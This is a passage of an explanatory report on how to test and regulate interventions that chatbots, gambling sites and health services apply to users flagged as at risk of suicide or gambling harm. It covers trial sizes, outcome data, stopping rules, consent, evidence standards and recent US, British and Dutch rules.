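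*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Suppose 0.20% of flagged people would die within a year and the intervention reduces this to 0.16%, preventing a fifth of deaths. The part in square brackets is about 0.0036 and the squared difference is 0.00000016, so the trial needs about 176,000 people per group. On average, there would be about 352 deaths in the group without the intervention and 282 in the group with it. This difference of 70 must be large compared with chance variation, which is typically about 25 deaths.

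The next table applies the formula to other versions of the trial.

| Outcome | Without intervention | With intervention | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one year | 0.20% | 0.16% | 176,000 |
| Deaths in one year, if the intervention reaches only half | 0.20% | 0.18% | 744,000 |
| Deaths in two years, if the effect lasts | 0.40% | 0.32% | 88,000 |
| Deaths in two years, if the effect ends after one | 0.40% | 0.36% | 371,000 |
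| Suicide attempts | 5% | 4% | 6,700 |

Halving the reach more than quadruples the size of trial needed, so improving reach first may be the cheapest way to make a trial feasible.

Longer follow-up records more deaths, which makes an effect easier to detect only if the effect lasts. If the effect ends after one year, the second year adds deaths that the intervention could not have prevented, and a two-year trial needs about twice as many people as a one-year trial. People also leave the service over time, and some in the control group may get the intervention anyway.

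In this example, a trial that counts suicide attempts instead of deaths can be about 26 times smaller. But a fall in recorded attempts may not mean a fall in deaths, and the REACH VET evaluations did not resolve whether it does.

Several services can pool their users if they agree in advance on the intervention, the threshold and the outcome. But an average can hide important differences between services. Wilson and colleagues tested the same alert at six hospitals in one health system and found no overall effect on deaths. At the two non-teaching hospitals, though, 15.6% of patients with a visible alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those with a silent one.

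A chatbot company such as OpenAI could find enough people for a very large trial within days, but it has no way of knowing which participants die.

### Measuring harm outside the service

The best outcome data are recorded in a way the intervention can't affect. Death records come closest to this. Dent and colleagues used national death certificates, which include veterans who had stopped using VA care. The drawback is delay, as their 2025 study included deaths only up to 2021.

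Medical records are quicker but less complete. An intervention that makes people more willing to see a doctor can also appear to increase harm, because more of it is recorded. This might explain why the STORM trial found fewer deaths but no fall in recorded overdoses and accidents.

For gambling, bank data would show a customer's payments to every gambling company, so they would reveal gamblers moving from one site to another, which a single site's records miss. Many players in the Netherlands, for example, have accounts with several sites. Bank data would also show missed bills, overdrafts and new loans, which are more direct measures of harm than the amount staked. They would not show cash spending or payments from accounts at other banks.

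To link any of these records to a user, a service must know who the user is and usually needs their consent. It could ask a sample of users for consent before it flags anyone, then randomise those who agree and are later flagged. People who agree may differ from other users, so the results may not apply to everyone, but the comparison between the randomised groups would still be fair.

### Registered plans and access to data

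A company with hundreds of measures of user behaviour will almost always find some that improved. Researchers can guard against this by publicly registering the main outcome, follow-up period and analysis method before the trial begins. They can still make changes later, but readers can see them. The STORM researchers registered their trial in 2017 and added deaths as an outcome after it had started. This is a reason to treat the fall in deaths as a promising finding that needs another trial.

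Changing a study's plan can also make a result more credible if the change is made before the data come in. Wilson and colleagues added a comparison between hospitals to their plan before alerts began at either of the two hospitals where more patients later died. The idea of grouping hospitals by whether they taught medical students came afterwards, so it is much less certain that this difference explains the deaths.

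Trial reports also need to explain how the researchers assigned people to groups. Riley and colleagues found that the most common fault in randomised trials of gambling tools was not describing this properly, or not saying whether the people assessing the results knew who was in which group.

Even a good plan offers little protection if the company controls the data. It could leave out customers who closed their accounts, or count only people who opened a message. Outside researchers therefore need the original list of everyone assigned to each group, including people with silent flags. Access mattered in the Wisconsin study, where the state gave university researchers its prediction models and nearly a decade of data, and they published a result much less favorable than the state's own claims.

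### When to stop a trial

A trial needs rules for stopping early if people are coming to harm. Checking the results repeatedly makes it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for a real effect, so stopping early should require stronger evidence than usual. In the kidney trial, an independent board assessed the data four times, including one formal analysis halfway through. The guidelines called for stopping for benefit if the p-value was 0.001 or less, and for harm if it was 0.005 or less. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect, so the guidelines required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

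These checks pooled data from all six hospitals, so they could not detect that patients were dying more often at two of them. The STORM trial also showed harm in a subgroup. Auty, Barr and Frakt (2023) found in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* that mandatory review increased the odds of death among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. The odds were even higher among those whose opioids were stopped after the review, although those patients may already have been in more danger. A safety board should therefore check the groups most likely to be harmed separately, and expect some false alarms because it is making more comparisons.

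In a suicide prevention trial, deaths alone are too rare to give early warning of harm. The monitoring board also needs to track more common events, such as emergency visits, and to include people who refuse the intervention. Leaving those people out caused the false alarm in the US outreach trial.

### Whether a control group is ethical

The main objection to a control group is that a service that knows someone may be in danger has a duty to help them. The Swedish researchers who studied calls to gamblers gave a similar reason for not withholding calls at random. The objection is strongest when the danger is immediate and the intervention is known to work, so nobody should randomise whether to help a person in the middle of a suicide attempt.

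Most of these interventions don't meet the second condition. Doctors call genuine uncertainty about which option is better *equipoise*, and Chinman and colleagues use it to justify the STORM trial. Withholding an intervention known to be better deprives the control group of help, but when there is equipoise, the control group may fare better, as it did in the outreach trial, where more patients harmed themselves after being offered skills training. A service that gives everyone an untested intervention is also experimenting on them, but without a control group it doesn't learn whether the intervention worked.

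A site that sets its threshold for calling customers at a risk score of 80 already withholds calls from those who score 79, many of whom are at risk. If it has too few staff to call everyone it flags, choosing whom to call by lottery is at least as fair as calling whoever comes first on the list.

Researchers can also limit the help they withhold. The STORM trial required reviews for the 1% of patients at highest risk throughout, and randomised only when reviews would extend to the next 4%. The Koko trial likewise gave a list of crisis services to everyone it flagged. This limits what a trial can measure. The STORM trial, for example, can't show whether reviews help the patients at highest risk.

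Consent is harder to resolve, because asking flagged people to join a trial tells them about the flag, which is itself an intervention. The ethics boards in the kidney trial waived consent for this reason and because they thought an alert posed minimal risk. After seeing the deaths at the two hospitals, Wilson and colleagues wrote that the assumption of minimal risk had "proved incorrect". A service could instead tell all users when they sign up that it tests its safety measures on randomly chosen users, and let them opt out. This would give users a choice without revealing who has a flag. However, few people read such notices, and a user who clicked "agree" a year ago has hardly given informed consent to a trial during a crisis.

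## What evidence to require before a system acts on users

A service should require stronger evidence for interventions that are more intrusive or harder to undo. A helpline panel needs less evidence because users can close it, and the service can withdraw it with little lost if it proves useless. Telling a mother that her son has written about suicide, or sending the police to visit a user, needs more because neither can be undone if it turns out to be a mistake.

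### A scale of requirements

The table proposes a standard for five kinds of intervention, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Intervention | What to know before launch | What to collect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | How well the detector works on real conversations, and how the system responds if the user refuses help | Use of help and later harm among users who randomly see different versions |
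| Product change or limit | Whether it changes behaviour in a randomised trial | Activity on other services, debts, complaints and appeals |
| Call from staff | Whether it helps people with the same flag in a randomised trial, without signs of added harm | Results for everyone flagged, including people who refuse or don't answer |
| Alert to a relative | The same, plus how often reviewers are right and how often relatives make things worse | What happened after each alert, according to both the user and the relative |
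| Alert to police | Whether this person is in immediate danger and nothing milder would work in time, in a clinician's judgement | The outcome of every visit, including injuries and visits to people in no danger |

**Helpline messages** do almost no harm to a person flagged by mistake, so a service can start showing them without waiting for a trial that measures suicide attempts. But Nepal and colleagues recommend testing every new version of a chatbot, including what it does after a user refuses help. The service can run a trial during the launch by randomly assigning users to see different messages.

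**Limits** take a choice away from people who may not have a problem, but an operator can lift a limit the same day. Britain's Gambling Commission treats an imposed limit as a stronger measure than a phone call, which a customer can end by hanging up. Calls require more evidence here because the customer has to face a stranger's judgement. The gamblers surveyed by Raja and colleagues also wanted far more certainty before personal outreach than before a limit. A trial of limits should measure betting or harm, since the Paf prompts led many more customers to set limits without reducing their losses.

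Even a friendly call can do harm, as the skills training in the US outreach trial may have. A trial therefore has to be large enough to detect an increase in harm as well as a decrease. It should also select users with the flag the service plans to use, unlike the Norwegian trial, which picked customers by their losses.

**Alerts to relatives** involve someone the service doesn't know, and a small pilot without incidents is only weak evidence that they are safe. If none of *n* alerts leads to serious harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 alerts without an incident, the rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that sent 10,000 alerts a year would seriously harm about 100 people a year.

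When someone is in immediate danger, a service can't wait for a randomised trial before alerting police, so it must make a judgement about that person instead. It can still learn which response works best, for example by having a crisis worker phone the person first in a random half of the less urgent cases.

### Acting now or waiting for proof

The main argument for acting now is that people are dying while researchers plan their trials. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In a California Senate press release, his parents call the law "a serious and much needed step forward" and say they hear of new harms every day. Requiring proof of fewer deaths could also mean a very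 long wait, since collecting enough data for REACH VET would take nearly 30 years.

People who want proof first reply that well-meant help can make things worse, and that once everyone receives it, there is no control group to show the harm. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen made a related point to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), he warned that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later, and that companies may then use the approval to shield themselves from people they have harmed.

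A randomised launch avoids much of this conflict. Suppose 1,000 of a service's flagged users would die by suicide each year, and a new intervention will either prevent 200 of these deaths or cause 200 more. The table compares two plans over ten years.

| | If it helps | If it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to everyone for ten years | 2,000 lives saved | 2,000 lives lost |
| Give it to a random half for one year, then to everyone or no one | 1,900 lives saved | 100 lives lost |

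Running the trial means 100 more deaths if the intervention helps and 1,900 fewer if it harms. Launching for everyone is therefore better on average only if the intervention has more than a 95% chance of helping. If the possible harm were half as large, the threshold would still be about 90%. Few interventions that services now use have enough evidence to justify that much confidence.

This example assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that the service acts on it. An effect of this size would be clear among the roughly 900 deaths in a trial of a helpful intervention, but a much smaller effect would not. The service also has to know which users came to harm, and a chatbot company could learn this only for users who had agreed to link their medical records.

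The example is also an argument against waiting, because a trial offers the intervention to half the flagged users immediately. Close supervision can make the early stages safer. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the FDA's advisers that staff monitored every message in near real time during a randomised trial of his therapy chatbot, Therabot, and stepped in when necessary. This is practical for a few hundred volunteers, though it would be impossible for all of ChatGPT's users.

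### Responding as a duty

Another view is that a service must sometimes respond whatever the measured effect. A chatbot that goes on helping with homework after a user says they intend to die has failed that user, even if no study shows that helpline numbers save lives. Similarly, a gambling company that believes a customer can't afford their losses should stop taking their money because the company is contributing to the harm, even if the customer will lose the money on another site.

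The duty to help users at risk is a good reason to respond, but it doesn't determine what the response should be. It can justify asking whether a user is safe, offering a helpline number or refusing a bet, but not an intervention that leaves people worse off. The duty is also weaker when the person has not said anything and a model has flagged them from medical records.

A duty can also be reduced to its simplest form. All 17 chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues met that minimum by giving a crisis referral, regardless of how they behaved after the user declined it.

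### Changing the service for everyone

A service can also make itself safer for all its users instead of singling some out. This protects people the detector misses, labels nobody, and gives users no reason to hide what they are going through. Adam's Law takes this approach for children alongside its rules on crises. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits a child by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications and most memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

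The usual objection to universal changes is that they restrict people who don't need protection, so they have to be mild or apply to a limited group such as children. They also don't replace a response to someone in immediate danger, and some could interfere with it. The time limits in Adam's Law have no exception for emergencies, so a teenager might reach the limit during a crisis.

A second New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, could cause more serious problems. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that it bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors. The text of the law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans using information about a minor's health or wellbeing from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. This appears to rule out the safety summaries that ChatGPT uses to remember earlier signs of danger.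 Adam's Law avoids the problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety.

The New York law also bans chatbots from asking minors about their emotions except in direct response to what they wrote. A cautious company might therefore stop its chatbot from checking on a teenager who has mentioned suicide and then changed the subject. Universal changes need testing too, because they can remove protection as well as add it.

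### What the rules require

Most current rules tell services to follow a procedure, not to show that it works.

| Rule | Main requirement | Procedure or results |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Refer users in crisis and count the referrals | Procedure |
| California, Adam's Law | Assess risks to children, respond to crises and commission audits | Mostly procedure, with some testing of safeguards |
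| New York, first law | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users | Procedure |
| New York, second law | Remove certain features for minors | Procedure |
| FDA's advisers | Run trials of chatbots that treat mental illness | Results, but only as advice |
| Britain, gambling | Monitor customers, intervene and measure the change | Procedure, with a weak measure of results |
| Netherlands, gambling | Monitor customers and contact those who show signs of a problem | Procedure |
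| NICE, self-harm care | Assess people's needs instead of selecting patients by risk score | Procedure |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law probably applies to some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition covers chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made and what protocols they use.

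The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in danger, or if the detector has improved or is raising more false alarms. The law also limits these reports to the listed items, so a company that knew what happened to its users could not include that. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version would have required regular outside audits and data on how often suicidal thoughts came up. The final law requires neither. It does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal points out that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

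Adam's Law comes closer to requiring evidence of results. From July 2027, companies that allow children to use their companion chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed one. By 2029, they must also have an independent audit that documents how they tested whether their safeguards work. The law doesn't define "work", so a company could apparently rely on a test of its chatbot's replies to scripted messages, without finding out whether any child was safer. The public will see only a summary of the audit, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

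When a child is in imminent danger, the law lets companies choose between alerting a parent whose account is linked to the child's and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. They may alert the parent only if this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and they must tell the child. Lecher omits this choice, reporting that the law will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

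New York's first AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Companies can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). A company can comply even if no user contacts the crisis services.

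Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared 12 state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that all of them require detection and referral. Nepal and colleagues write that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when a user refuses a referral. Oregon's law comes close to doing so. Starting in 2027, it will require companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how to intervene further when someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. But the options haven't been tested in trials, so best practice is still largely expert opinion.

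In November 2025, the FDA's advisers considered chatbots that act as medical devices, such as a prescription chatbot that treats depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted studies to include realistic patients and to count adverse events and false negatives (cases the software misses). They doubted that people on a waiting list make a good control group. They also wanted monitoring after launch and large, well-controlled trials before children use such a device.

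This is the most demanding standard of the eight, but it is only advice. It also doesn't cover general chatbots, so a company may have to run trials for a chatbot it markets as a treatment for depression but not for one like ChatGPT. Thomas Hull, who spoke about the Ash chatbot, argued that wellness products can remain low-risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman of the research centre NCHR told the same meeting that the distinction between wellness and medical tools is flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

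Britain requires gambling operators to monitor customers and act on signs of harm. It also expects them to check whether those signs then decrease, but regression to the mean alone could cause a decrease. If regulators also required a randomised control group, operators would have to test whether their interventions reduce those signs.

Since the Dutch online gambling market opened in October 2021, licensed operators have had to monitor customers for signs of problem gambling and contact those who show them, according to Auer and Griffiths. They write that most European countries have similar rules, but that there is little research on whether such contact works. The Dutch regulator did evaluate the results of its later deposit rules itself, which is an advantage because it can compare all licensed companies.

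NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, tells staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm in people who have harmed themselves, or to decide which of them to treat or discharge. It says a mental health professional should instead assess each person's needs as soon as possible.

The evidence behind this rule is mainly about accuracy. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises research in which most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. According to newer guidance cited by NB Medical, a training provider for doctors, staff had judged 80% of mental health patients who died by suicide to be at low risk.

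That figure shows how dangerous it would be to refuse care to everyone with a low rating, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are useless. If staff rate 95% of patients as low-risk, the other 5% account for 20% of the deaths, so their risk is nearly five times as high. The argument against refusing care applies less to a chatbot that recognises what a user has just said, because the chatbot isn't predicting anything. However, it applies fully if the company then uses a score to decide who gets no response.

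### A decision about alerting relatives

Suppose a chatbot company wants to alert a relative whenever its reviewers think an adult user is in serious danger, even if the user has not agreed. Neither California nor New York law requires this. The best argument for it is that opt-in alerts miss people who have told only a chatbot, like the 29-year-old woman who confided only in ChatGPT. Doctors and nurses also sometimes share information without consent in an emergency.

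A company that wanted to alert a user's family would have to guess which relative to contact, and might choose someone the user is afraid of. Many people also confide in a chatbot because they don't want to worry their family. If they learn that it may contact their family, some will stop confiding in it.

Suppose a company sends relatives 1,000 alerts a month, and its reviewers are right about 700 of the users. Relatives respond in time and help 20% of those 700 users, or 140 people. The alerts make things worse for 5% of all 1,000 users, or 50 people. So far, the alerts help 90 more people than they harm.

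Suppose 5,000 users a month tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and a tenth of them stop because of the alerts. If the chatbot would have led 20% of those 500 to get help, 100 people miss out on that help. The alerts then do slightly more harm than good, even though 70% of them are correct. Nobody has measured the real figures, and the company can't take back an alert that goes to the wrong person.

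The company should therefore not launch the alerts. It should ask every adult to name a contact or decline, both at sign-up and again later. Paf's prompts greatly increased the number of users with deposit limits, and asking everyone could do the same for contacts. When someone seems to be in danger and has named nobody, the chatbot can ask whom they would be willing to tell, what worries them about telling that person, and whether they want help writing the message.

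A narrow exception is reasonable. If a clinician reviewing the conversation believes that the user is about to attempt suicide and the only alternative is to send the police, calling a relative the user has described as supportive may be the milder choice. A good model is NICE's advice that staff who have to breach confidentiality should keep the person involved in decisions and, where possible, tell them about the breach.

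For a teenager with a linked parent account, the company should offer a direct connection to a crisis line whenever there is imminent danger. It should also alert the parent, unless the conversation suggests that an alert could put the teenager at risk. Adam's Law allows both and requires companies to tell teenagers with linked accounts beforehand that a parent may receive an alert.

The company can revisit its decision about adults after testing alerts on users who have named a contact. In less urgent cases, it could randomly choose whether to alert the contact immediately or first encourage the user to get in touch, then compare how much harm follows in each group. These users are the most likely to benefit because they have someone they trust, so if immediate alerts don't help them, alerts without consent are unlikely to help other users. If immediate alerts do help, the company would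 still need to pilot alerts without consent in a few regions to find out how often relatives make things worse and how many users stop confiding in the chatbot.
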